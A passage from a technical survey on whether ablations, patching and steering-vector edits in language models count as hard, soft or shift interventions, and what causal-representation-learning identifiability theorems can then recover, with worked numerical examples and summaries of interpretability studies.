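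Suppose that after a soft intervention, z₁ and z₂ can take any combination of values between −1 and 1, so their joint support is a square. If u = z₂ + cz₁, the joint support of z₁ and u is a slanted parallelogram, because the range of u shifts with z₁. Requiring the estimates to have a rectangular support therefore rules out u, which the earlier theorems could not do.

With more latent variables, the result depends on how many of their ranges become independent of the target's. If there are five latent variables and the target's range becomes independent of the ranges of two others, one estimate depends on at most three latent variables, and two other estimates depend on none of those three. If the target's range becomes independent of all the other ranges, one estimate equals a single latent variable, up to scale and offset.

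Halving a link usually doesn't satisfy the condition. If z₁ and e are uniform between −1 and 1, the halved equation allows z₂ to lie between −0.2 and 1 when z₁ = 1, and between −1 and 0.2 when z₁ = −1, so its range still depends on z₁. Scaling has the same problem because it shrinks both ranges by the same factor, which leaves them different. Resampling from prompts with the same h could work if the component has the same range for every value of h and only how often each value occurs differs. Gaussian variables do not meet the theorem's conditions because their range is unbounded.

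Ahuja and colleagues tested the rectangular-support rule on ordinary simulated data but did not test soft interventions. The average correlation between recovered and true variables was 0.91 to 0.99 when the latent variables had independent ranges, and 0.59 to 0.73 when causal links made the ranges depend on each other.

### Mistaking a soft intervention for a hard one

The algorithm of Varici and colleagues first recovers each variable up to mixing with its ancestors, which works for both soft and hard interventions. If the user specifies that the interventions are hard, a last step removes this mixing. In the dataset where a variable was the target, the step adjusts that variable's estimate until it is uncorrelated with the estimates of the variables before it in the causal order. This is correct for a hard intervention because it makes the target independent of everything upstream.

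With the halved link, the adjustment goes wrong. Taking c = −0.4 gives

u = 0.4z₁ + 0.6e normally,  u = 0.6e after the ablation

so the ablation looks exactly like a hard intervention on u. In terms of the observations x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂, the correct answer is x₁ − x₂, which equals 2z₂. But the combination that is uncorrelated with z₁ in the ablated data is 3x₁ − 7x₂, which equals 10u. The researcher would report u, with a theorem that seems to guarantee it up to scale. More data would not reveal the mistake, because a true hard intervention on u would produce the same distributions. Halving z₂ itself, noise included, leads to the same wrong variable.

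The error grows with the strength of the surviving link. The correlations in the table are for ordinary data.

| Weight of z₁ after the ablation | Recovered variable | Correlation with z₂ | Correlation with z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | z₂ | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | z₂ − 0.2z₁ | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | z₂ − 0.4z₁ | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | z₂ − 0.6z₁ | 0.82 | 0.32 |

The problem barely lowers the correlation with the true variable, which is the usual score in simulations. With the halved link, the average over both variables would be 0.97, which is within the range that Buchholz and colleagues obtained with truly hard interventions. The causal conclusions are affected more, because the link from z₁ appears half as strong as it is and the recovered graph can include a false arrow. For example, if z₃ = z₂ + noise, then z₃ = u + 0.4z₁ + noise, so z₁ seems to influence z₃ directly as well as through u.

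If the mixing is linear and the remaining dependence is nonlinear, there may be no linear combination that is fully independent of z₁. An independence test could then reveal the mistake, but Varici and colleagues' algorithm checks only covariances. Running the same prompts with and without the ablation gives paired before-and-after data, which Ahuja and colleagues note are much more informative than separate distributions.

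The terminology makes it easy to mistake a soft intervention for a hard one. "Mean ablation" can refer to one constant or to a separate mean for each position. Geiger and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues use "resampling ablations" for replacements from inputs that agree on a hypothesised variable, but other researchers use almost the same name for independent draws. Treating a hard intervention as soft is much less risky. Theorem 1 of Varici and colleagues includes hard interventions as a special case, so under the theorem's conditions the researcher would get a weaker but correct result.

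## Added vectors and noise as shift interventions

Adding a vector or noise to a component is a shift intervention because, unlike scaling, it doesn't change how strongly the component depends on its parents. Shift interventions are poor evidence about causal structure, since in a linear model, data from shifts alone are compatible with every possible causal graph. The data do show how far each shift moves the variables downstream.

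### Three additive edits

Steering usually means adding a fixed vector to an activation:

a′ = a + αv

Here a is the activation, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. A common choice for v is a difference of class means, the average activation on prompts that show a trait minus the average on prompts that don't. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, computed such vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, using 50 pairs of prompts per trait. How v is computed does not affect the type of intervention, because v is the same for every input once computed. If α varied with the input, the edit would generally be soft but not a shift.

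The third edit adds Gaussian noise, with a new sample for each run. Causal tracing, an early method for finding where a language model stores facts, added noise to the vectors for the words that name the prompt's subject. It then restored individual activations, which is not an additive step, to find which ones brought back the right answer.

In the two-variable example, z₁ is standard normal and z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6e. The table compares additive edits of z₂ with a do-intervention.

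| Edit of z₂ | Mean of z₂ | Variance of z₂ | Average rise in z₂ per unit of z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Add noise with variance 0.64 | 0 | 1.64 | 0.8 |
| Set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noise lowers the correlation between z₁ and z₂ from 0.8 to 0.62, and stronger noise would lower it further. With limited data, heavy noise could therefore look like a hard intervention, even though z₂ still depends on z₁ as much as before.

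Buchholz and colleagues call an intervention "pure noise" if it changes only the offset or variance of a variable's noise and the variable has at least one parent. Both additive edits of z₂ fit this definition. Shifting z₁ counts as a perfect intervention instead, because z₁ has no parents.

Adding a vector also differs from removing a direction, which sets the activation's value along that direction to a constant. Suppose an activation's value along a unit vector v is 1, 3 or 5, depending on the input. Removing the direction makes it 0 every time, while subtracting 3v makes it −2, 0 or 2. The average is 0 in both cases, but after the subtraction the activation still carries all its information about the input.

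### Which latent variables a vector shifts

Suppose two neurons encode two latent variables linearly, z₁ along (1, 0) and z₂ along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.6, 0.8) raises z₂ by 1 and leaves z₁ unchanged. Adding (0, 1), which changes only the second neuron, raises z₂ by 1.25 and lowers z₁ by 0.75. In general, if a fixed vector is written as a combination of the latent directions, adding it shifts each latent variable by the coefficient on that variable's direction.

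A difference of class means may therefore shift several variables at once. If the formal prompts are also longer than the informal ones, the vector will include part of the encoding of length. Independent noise on every neuron usually shifts all the latent variables, often by correlated amounts. In this example, noise on the second neuron pushes z₁ and z₂ in opposite directions. Theorems for interventions on single variables cover neither case, but they could cover noise added along one latent direction.

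All of this assumes a linear encoding. If a neuron held the cube of a latent variable, adding 1 to the neuron would move the variable from 0 to 1 but from 2 to only 2.08. The edit would be a shift intervention on the neuron but a more general soft intervention on the latent variable.

### Why every causal graph fits

Write a linear causal model as

z = Az + n

where A holds the parents' weights and n holds the independent noise terms. With B = I − A, this becomes Bz = n, so

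z = B⁻¹n,  x = f(B⁻¹n)

where f is the mixing function. A shift of one latent variable adds a constant to one entry of n and changes neither B nor f. Now take the noise terms themselves as the latent variables, with no arrows between them, and use f∘B⁻¹ as the mixing function. This model produces the same x in every sample, with or without any of the shifts.

The same method works for any other graph without cycles. If its weights are Ã and B̃ = I − Ã, the latent variables B̃⁻¹n follow this graph, and the mixing function f∘B⁻¹B̃ maps them back to f(B⁻¹n). The argument also covers added noise, which likewise acts only on n. Buchholz and colleagues give this counterexample and explain that such interventions target the noise variables, not the causal variables. Their theorem for soft interventions excludes these interventions for this reason.

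In the running example, the observations are x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ − z₂. With n₁ = z₁ and n₂ = 0.6e, they become

x₁ = 1.8n₁ + n₂,  x₂ = 0.2n₁ − n₂

| Dataset | Mean of x₁ | Mean of x₂ | Variance of x₁ | Variance of x₂ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| z₁ shifted by 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| z₂ shifted by 1 | 1 | −1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Noise with variance 0.64 added to z₂ | 0 | 0 | 4.24 | 1.04 | −0.64 |

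A model in which n₁ and n₂ are unconnected causes predicts every number in the table, and so does a model with the arrow reversed. In the reversed model, for example, w₂ = n₂ and w₁ = 0.5w₂ + n₁, with x₁ = 1.8w₁ + 0.1w₂ and x₂ = 0.2w₁ − 1.1w₂. Shifting w₂ by 1 raises w₁ by 0.5, which moves the mean of x by (1, −1), as in the table. Any other weight would work in place of 0.5, given a suitable mixing function.

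Zhang and colleagues give a similar example of a reversed arrow. In their true model, every intervention changes the distribution of all the target's descendants. This is enough to find ancestors when researchers observe the causal variables directly, but not when the variables are unobserved, because a linear combination such as z₂ − 0.8z₁ can cancel the effect of a shift.

An edit can reveal the arrow from z₁ to z₂ only if it changes how z₂ depends on z₁. One option is to shift z₁ and resample z₂ from its own distribution. Both edits are perfect interventions, so the theorem of Buchholz and colleagues for such interventions applies. The shift is not an empty intervention, whereas resampling z₁ from its own distribution would be.

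### What shifts reveal

Shifting a variable shows its total effect on the variables downstream. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* explains that in a linear model, this effect is a sum over all the causal paths from the shifted variable. Suppose a influences c directly with weight 0.6, and also through b with weights 0.5 and 0.8. Raising a by 1 then raises c by 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. Measuring the change in c gives this total but not how much of it went through b.

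If the mixing is also linear, total effects are enough to predict new combinations of shifts. All the models above predict that raising z₁ by 2 and lowering z₂ by 1 moves the mean of x by (2.6, 1.4), but their predictions for ablations differ. Setting z₂ to 0 gives x₁ and x₂ a variance of 1 each, while setting n₂ to 0 in the model without arrows gives variances of 3.24 and 0.04. A researcher with only steering data could therefore predict the effects of further steering correctly but those of zero ablation badly.

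Shifts can also recover the noise terms, even when the mixing is nonlinear. In the example, the log density of x with the shift minus the log density without it is

z₁ shifted by 1:  n₁ − 0.5

z₂ shifted by 1:  2.78n₂ − 1.39

The second expression gives n₂ = z₂ − 0.8z₁ for every observation, up to scale and offset. This is the part of z₂ that z₁ does not explain, and its correlation with z₂ is only 0.6. A researcher who mistook the shift for a hard intervention would report n₂ as z₂. That error is larger than any in the previous section's table of misread soft interventions. The result is consistent with Theorem 3 of Buchholz and colleagues, which guarantees recovery from pure shifts only up to a linear map.

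In a language model, the effect of a push is not constant. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, added vectors for 50 concepts to the activations of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the change in the probability of words associated with each concept, and approximated it as a product of three factors:

- capacity, the sensitivity of the output to movement along the vector
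- responsiveness, how readily the concept's words can gain probability in the current context
- alignment, how well the vector matches the direction that promotes the concept in that context

Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it, so that a vector suppressed its own concept. The edit is still an exact shift of the activation, but the average downstream change describes only the prompts the researcher averaged over.

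### Nonlinear mechanisms and non-Gaussian noise

Every graph still fits a linear model when the noise is non-Gaussian, because the derivation above never uses the shape of the noise distribution. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* shows that, with linear mixing and non-Gaussian noise, ordinary data alone determine the combined matrix of mixing and total effects, up to the order and scale of its columns. A model without arrows can always account for that matrix. Shifts then add little beyond showing which column belongs to which edit. The paper's theorem for soft interventions requires every parent's weight to change, which excludes pure shifts. Even when that condition holds, no number of soft interventions identifies all the parameters.

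A more modest goal is to identify which latent variables have changed. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) proves that this is possible in linear models with linear mixing, even with fewer datasets than latent variables. "Shift" in that title means a change of mechanism in general, including changes to the whole causal graph.

Nonlinear mechanisms can help if the mixing is linear. Take z₂ = z₁² + n₂ and shift z₂ by c. If n₂ is Gaussian with variance σ², the score (the gradient of the log density) changes by

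(c/σ²)(−2z₁, 1)

The direction of this change varies with z₁, so over many samples the changes span two dimensions. With the linear mechanism z₂ = 0.8z₁ + n₂, every change is a multiple of (−0.8, 1), so the changes span only one dimension. Theorem 2 of Varici and colleagues requires two dimensions for a variable with one parent. The nonlinear model meets this condition, so shifts could reveal its full graph and recover each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents.

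The theorems of Zhang and colleagues, which allow polynomial mixing, also cover shifts if no linear combination cancels their effect. They show that many nonlinear models and soft interventions satisfy this condition. The quadratic mechanism z₂ = z₁² + noise, with z₁ standard normal, satisfies it when an intervention changes the variance of z₁, but not when it shifts z₁. For example, shifting z₁ by 1 changes the combination z₂ − z₁ from z₁² − z₁ + noise to z₁² + z₁ + noise, which has the same distribution because z₁ is symmetric around 0. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that the arrow from z₁ to z₂ can be recovered from such a shift, though it may still be recoverable.

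The gene-expression model represents activating a gene as a shift of a latent variable, and it sorted the 105 genes into seven groups with a causal graph between them. Two of the recovered links, from the gene DUSP9 to MAPK1 and ETS2, match earlier findings. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because most of the graph has no known answer to compare with.

If the mixing is unrestricted and each latent variable equals a function of its parents plus a noise term, nonlinear mechanisms no longer help with identification. Let S be the function that computes all the latent variables from the noise terms n, so x = g(S(n)). A shift of a latent variable is still a shift of its noise term, so treating n as the latent variables, with no causal links between them and with mixing function g∘S, produces the same data. This extension of the counterexample is an inference, but it fits the published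 theorems. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow unrestricted mixing but require perfect interventions.

| Mechanisms | Mixing | What pure shifts allow |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian noise | Linear or nonlinear | Every graph fits |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Linear or nonlinear | Every graph fits |
| Nonlinear with added noise | Unrestricted | Every graph fits |
| Nonlinear | Linear or polynomial | Recovery of the graph under further conditions |

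The varying effects that Shafran and Geva measured show that language models are not linear, but they don't show which row applies, because either nonlinear mechanisms or nonlinear mixing in the later layers could cause the variation. To use the last row, a researcher would have to argue that those layers are close to linear or polynomial.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector's effect on the output may not show which direction matters. Adding a small αv to an activation changes the output by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each entry of the activation. If J sends some nonzero vector v₀ to zero, then v and v + v₀ have the same approximate effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath use this to prove that, under the linear approximation, infinitely many vectors are indistinguishable by their outputs when such a v₀ exists.

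They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by adding random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to v. With ten random vectors per trait, the difference in trait scores averaged 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random vector of length 1 may be small compared with a difference between class means.

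They also compared each mean-difference vector with the direction in which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The difference would also be small if neither vector changed sentiment much. Shafran and Geva support the general claim more directly. They found that the output's sensitivity was concentrated in a median of roughly 23 to 47 of the thousands of directions in an activation, depending on the model.

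The output is therefore often a poor choice of observed data x for identification, because two shifts that differ by v₀ produce almost the same output. Activations a few layers after the edit would probably be better, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Researchers may be able to find steering vectors without learning which concepts cause which. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) recover the direction of each concept from differences between activations. They start with pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", and they don't need labels for which concepts changed. For each pair, the method takes the difference between the model's final-layer activations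 and learns to rebuild it from as few concept changes as possible.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- Different combinations of changes in the varying concepts produce different changes in the activations. There can be no more varying concepts than dimensions, although the model may represent many more concepts in total.
- The concept changes span every direction, so no combination of varying concepts stays fixed in all pairs.
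- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must together include changes in all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, without a fixed relation between them.

The first three assumptions identify the concept changes up to a linear map, and the fourth, together with the sparsity constraint, identifies them up to order and scale. For example, suppose half the pairs change only concept 1 and half change only concept 2, so the true description has one change per pair. If one learned coordinate mixed the two concepts while the other matched a single concept, half the pairs would appear to have two changes. That would raise the average to 1.5, which the constraint rules out. The constraint works even if every pair changes all but one of the concepts.

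Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the average correlation between learned and labelled concepts. The other sparse autoencoders learn from activations instead of differences, and the linear probes learn from concept labels.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best other sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, one concept | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
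| Two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is largest for correlated concepts in simple word pairs. On real datasets, it is smaller and the scores are well below 1. For refusal, the difference is within the reported uncertainty. The theory assumes that the number of learned coordinates equals the number of varying concepts, but in their experiments Joshi and colleagues used as many coordinates as the activation has dimensions. In a separate test, using more coordinates than the theory assumes substantially lowered the correlation with the true concepts but improved steering accuracy.

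The learned directions worked as steering vectors. A direction learned from changing occupation words from English to French also worked on words for household objects, while directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. Adding the gender direction to Gemma's last layer produced more female pronouns, at lower strengths than a direction from a standard sparse autoencoder required.

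The shifts that identify the concepts come from natural texts, and researchers add vectors only afterwards, to use what the method has learned. The guarantee therefore does not cover data collected by steering, and such data could break its assumptions. If a researcher ran each prompt with and without a push on z₁ in the running example, z₂ would always change by exactly 0.8 times as much, which violates the fourth assumption. A method that rewards sparsity would also choose the model without arrows, because a push on z₁ counts as one change in that model but two in the true model. The problem should not arise between variables in the same layer, because none of them influences another, but the experiments do not test either case.

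## How off-distribution activations break the correspondence

The identifiability theorems allow unusual values. In the running example, a researcher could set z₂ to 100 and still recover it, provided the observations followed the same equations as before. An ablation breaks the correspondence when those equations stop holding. This can happen because training shaped the network's weights using only the activations that training inputs produced, so later layers may treat other activations quite differently.

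### The same weights, a different function

An ablation does not change the network's weights. McGrath and colleagues define the edited network as identical to the original except for the one function that the researcher replaces. In that sense, the mixing function and all the other mechanisms stay the same in every run. But the theorems also assume that the mixing function has a certain form, such as linear or injective, and this must hold for every value in every dataset. Data from ordinary runs can support that assumption only for the values that occur in those runs.

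Suppose that x₂ has a ceiling:

x₁ = z₁ + z₂,  x₂ = z₁ − z₂ or 5, whichever is smaller

In ordinary data, z₁ − z₂ has a standard deviation of 0.63. The ceiling is almost eight standard deviations away, so the data look exactly like the output of linear mixing. Under do(z₂ = −10), z₁ − z₂ equals z₁ + 10, which is above the ceiling in practically every sample, so x₂ stays at 5 while x₁ still varies. A researcher who follows Ahuja and colleagues looks for the combination that the intervention holds constant, and finds x₂. But in ordinary data x₂ equals z₁ − z₂, which has a correlation of only −0.32 with z₂. The researcher therefore reports the wrong variable, and the procedure does not detect the error.

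Under do(z₂ = 100), z₁ − z₂ is far below the ceiling and the researcher gets the right answer, even though 100 is ten times as far from the ordinary values as −10. An unusual value leads to a wrong answer only if the mixing function takes a different form there.

### How far edits move activations

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that copying coordinates between activations can produce an activation outside the natural range, even when every copied value is ordinary. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. In the worst case, copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% beyond the edge. If both points are drawn uniformly from the disc, about 9% of such patches land outside it.

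They also prove that every possible coordinate patch stays inside a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values, so that each coordinate's range doesn't depend on the values of the others. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The condition is closely related to the rectangular support in Ahuja and colleagues' theorem for soft interventions.

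Grant and colleagues then measured the change for three methods in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- adding a difference of means, which is a shift
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them
- copying values from another input along learned directions, a method called distributed alignment search

Grant and colleagues compared the edited activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the average distance that points in one set have to move to match another set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than in a baseline that compared natural activations with each other. They reduced the divergence by adding a "counterfactual latent" loss when training the intervention.

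Not every experiment finds such a change. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise in Gemma 3 kept the length of the activation between 0.91 and 1.10 times its original value, while the lengths of natural activations mostly differed from each other by factors of 0.90 to 1.11. The cosine similarity between edited and original activations stayed above 0.99. But high cosine similarity is weak evidence that an edited activation is natural, because activations from different inputs also had cosine similarities of about 0.997 or more. An edit could combine features in a way that no input does and barely change the activation's length or cosine similarity.

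These distances measure whether activations moved, but not whether the equations that describe ordinary data still hold in the later layers. Grant and colleagues stress that their measurements do not invalidate the three methods.

### Units that ordinary inputs never activate

A small network that Grant and colleagues built by hand shows how an edit can change the equations. Three units take a vector of four activations as input. Each outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive, and the network assigns the vector to class A if the sum of the outputs is positive. The edit adds the difference between the two class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B vector to turn it into a class A vector.

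| Activation vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B input, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
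| Mean of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit flips both class B inputs, but it flips the first one entirely through unit 3. That unit is inactive on all four natural inputs, so deleting it would not change any of their outputs. The natural data are therefore consistent with a mixing function that has only two units, but the edited data require a third. In the last row, which relates to mean ablation, the average of two class A activations has a sum of zero, so the network does not assign it to class A.

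The effect can also depend on context. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context variable. Under the extended network's equations, the edited first input moves from class A to class C once the context variable exceeds 0.75, whereas unedited inputs move only above 1.25. An experiment that kept the context variable at or below 0.75 would always find the intended class and miss the change.

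A further example breaks a cancellation. Let the output be

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and suppose that h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs. Both vary, but together they never affect y. If all four equal 1, then y = 1. Copying h₂ = 3 from another input gives y = −1 and reverses a decision based on the sign of y. Every number in the edited vector is ordinary, but h₁ and h₂ now differ, which never happens naturally. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellations of this kind unlikely in practical networks.

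Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a related problem with dormant subspaces, directions that affect the output but do not vary across ordinary inputs. Suppose that an activation's value d along one direction is 1 or −1 depending on the input, but later layers ignore d. Its value s along a second, perpendicular direction affects the output but is always 0. The researcher patches along the diagonal between the two, copying from an input with d = 1 into a run with d = −1. The patch adds 1 to both values:

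d = −1 + 1 = 0,  s = 0 + 1 = 1

The network ignores d and never varies s, but patching along the diagonal changes the output, which makes the diagonal look like a variable that the network uses. The patch is a do-intervention on the value along the diagonal, but that value is not a variable in the network's ordinary computation. Because s never varies in ordinary data, those data also contain no information about how later layers respond to it.

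Wu and colleagues replied that a direction can faithfully represent a concept without being perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore, according to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). A patch that partly uses ignored directions is therefore not necessarily an illusion, but a researcher still has to show that the component that affects the output varies on ordinary inputs.

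### Unrelated variables joined by an edit

Sutter and colleagues show that even when both directions are active on ordinary inputs, they can have nothing to do with each other. Their example uses a deliberately false rule of English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. They trained an invertible linear change of coordinates for Pythia-1B so that copying one coordinate between sentences would make the model's outputs follow this rule. The training succeeded, although the rule would not help a language model predict English.

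The learned coordinate reads the subject's gender and writes to the verb's number. If d is the gender value and s is the number value, copying the coordinate from another sentence gives approximately

new s = old s + k(d in the other sentence − d in the current sentence)

for some strength k. After the edit, s depends on the current subject's gender, which did not influence it before. By the convention that Jørgensen and colleagues follow, interventions never create new dependencies, so this edit is not an intervention on verb number, hard or soft.

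Sutter and colleagues call such a coordinate a parasite feature and prove that it exists under fairly mild conditions. One direction must clearly separate the inputs by some property, another must steer the output, and the activations' distance from the steering threshold must be large enough relative to their spread within each class. A suitable linear map can then make the network pass the intervention test for a rule that joins the two. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

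The second experiment tested a more plausible variable, the "carry the one" in two-digit addition. Sutter and colleagues found a coordinate in Llama-3.1-8B that could change the tens digit as the hypothesis predicts. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that contains it lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left accuracy at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on the coordinate, but not proof, because other components might have compensated for its removal.

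Sutter and colleagues note that a parasite feature can involve an edited activation that the model produces naturally for other inputs. Checking that edited activations look natural would not detect such a feature.

### Deleting information and inserting the wrong information

An ablation can do harm by deleting information or by inserting misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence about two people, replacing the component's output with their best constant raised the loss less than other ablations did.

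| Ablation | Best constant's loss increase as a share of this ablation's |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Mean | 33.0% |
| Resample | 17.7% |

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all replace an activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, so deletion of that information cannot explain why they do different amounts of damage. For the median component, spoofing therefore accounts for at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 67% from mean ablation and 82% from resampling.

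Li and Janson distinguish two forms of spoofing, and only the second threatens the theorems' assumption that the equations still hold. In the first, the network treats the current input like a different input. For example, if a component encodes a name and the ablation inserts another name, the network may complete the sentence with the new name. The prediction gets worse, but the later mechanisms work normally, so the edit is a successful hard intervention. In the second, the inserted value conflicts with the rest of the input, and later activations become unlike any that occurred in training. The loss does not separate the two forms, so the percentages measure how much the choice of replacement matters but not how often a mechanism fails.

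The choice of corruption method also affects which components seem important. Li and Janson ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, corrupting the words that name the subject with either Gaussian noise at three times the natural standard deviation or a trained constant. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% there. Groups of five layers centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore produced a weaker peak and made the middle layers seem more involved.

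### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates a component, later layers often compensate. McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the middle of a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual questions, and found that this compensation offset about 70% of the drop in the preferred answer's score. Some later attention layers contributed more to the answer, and some later layers that normally suppress it did so less.

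*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three main heads that write the correct name in GPT-2 small changes the model's margin for that name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

This looks like a violation of modularity, the assumption that an intervention on one variable leaves all other mechanisms alone. But modularity concerns the functions, and a component's output can change because its inputs changed. McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a toy model:

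y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input and x normally equals u. The backup f outputs 0 when x = u, and u otherwise. Without an ablation, y = x = u. If the researcher sets x to 0, the backup turns on and y is still u. The function f is the same in both cases.

A causal model that leaves out the backup fails. Ordinary data contain only cases with x = u, so they cannot distinguish "y copies x" from "y copies u". A researcher who assumed the first would conclude that the ablation had changed the mechanism of y. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves a similar limit for real components. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations, derivatives and effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant component, so only removing the main component reveals the difference.

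Many compensating components may not be dormant at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they already push against the main signal in the unedited model, so removing the signal only releases them. They studied true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed these core neurons from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured the contribution of later directions:

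contribution = baseline + γ × dose

The dose is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint between the two statements' values and −1 for the value from the opposite statement. The contribution changed nearly linearly with dose, whereas it would have stayed flat and then jumped if self-repair switched on only after a failure. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two further doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they worked against the core signal.

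By this account, self-repair leaves the mechanisms intact, so theorems that assume fixed mechanisms could still apply. But the evidence covers only one task and one position in the text, and the response is linear only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond full reversal, it levels off, like the ceiling in the earlier example.

Zero ablation can easily leave this range. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 5 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 4, so each value is 1 away from it. Zero is 4 away, on the same side as the true statement. Zeroing the neuron is therefore a dose of 4 for the true statement, which strengthens its original signal, and a dose of −4 for the false one, which reverses its signal and makes it much stronger. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but when a pair's values are nearly equal, even a small distance between the mean and the midpoint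 is a large dose.

Normalisation creates a different problem, because many transformers rescale the activation vector before it enters each layer, so removing one component changes the scale of what the others receive. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives this interaction for an attention head and the block of neurons that follows it. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, a purely additive model tended to predict the effects of 39 ablations less well when the interaction was stronger (rank correlation −0.83). Strong interactions make linear mixing a poor assumption even though every function stays fixed. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

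Khemais also shows that redundancy alone can look like self-repair. Suppose that a network answers yes when

a₁ + a₂ − 1 > 0

and that both components equal 2 on one input and 0 on another. Copying either component from the first input to the second turns the answer from no to yes, since 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. Zeroing either one on the first input leaves the answer at yes, for the same reason. Neither component reacts to the loss of the other, and the equation describes every case correctly.

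### Natural edits can identify less

Hard interventions identify variables because they break the natural dependence between a variable and its parents, which creates combinations that are rare or absent in ordinary data. A researcher might respond to the problems above by choosing edits that keep activations as natural as possible, but such edits may preserve the dependence that a hard intervention needs to break.

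In the running example, z₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6e. When z₁ = 2, z₂ normally has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The table shows how far different edits move z₂ from 1.6, in units of this conditional standard deviation.

| Edit of z₂ when z₁ = 2 | New value | Distance from 1.6 | What this type of intervention can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the link from z₁ | 0.8 | 1.3 | z₂ mixed with z₁ |
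| Add 1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | Only the noise in z₂ |
| Set to the mean | 0 | 2.7 | z₂, up to scale and offset |
| Resample, with a draw of −1 | −1 | 4.3 | z₂, up to scale |

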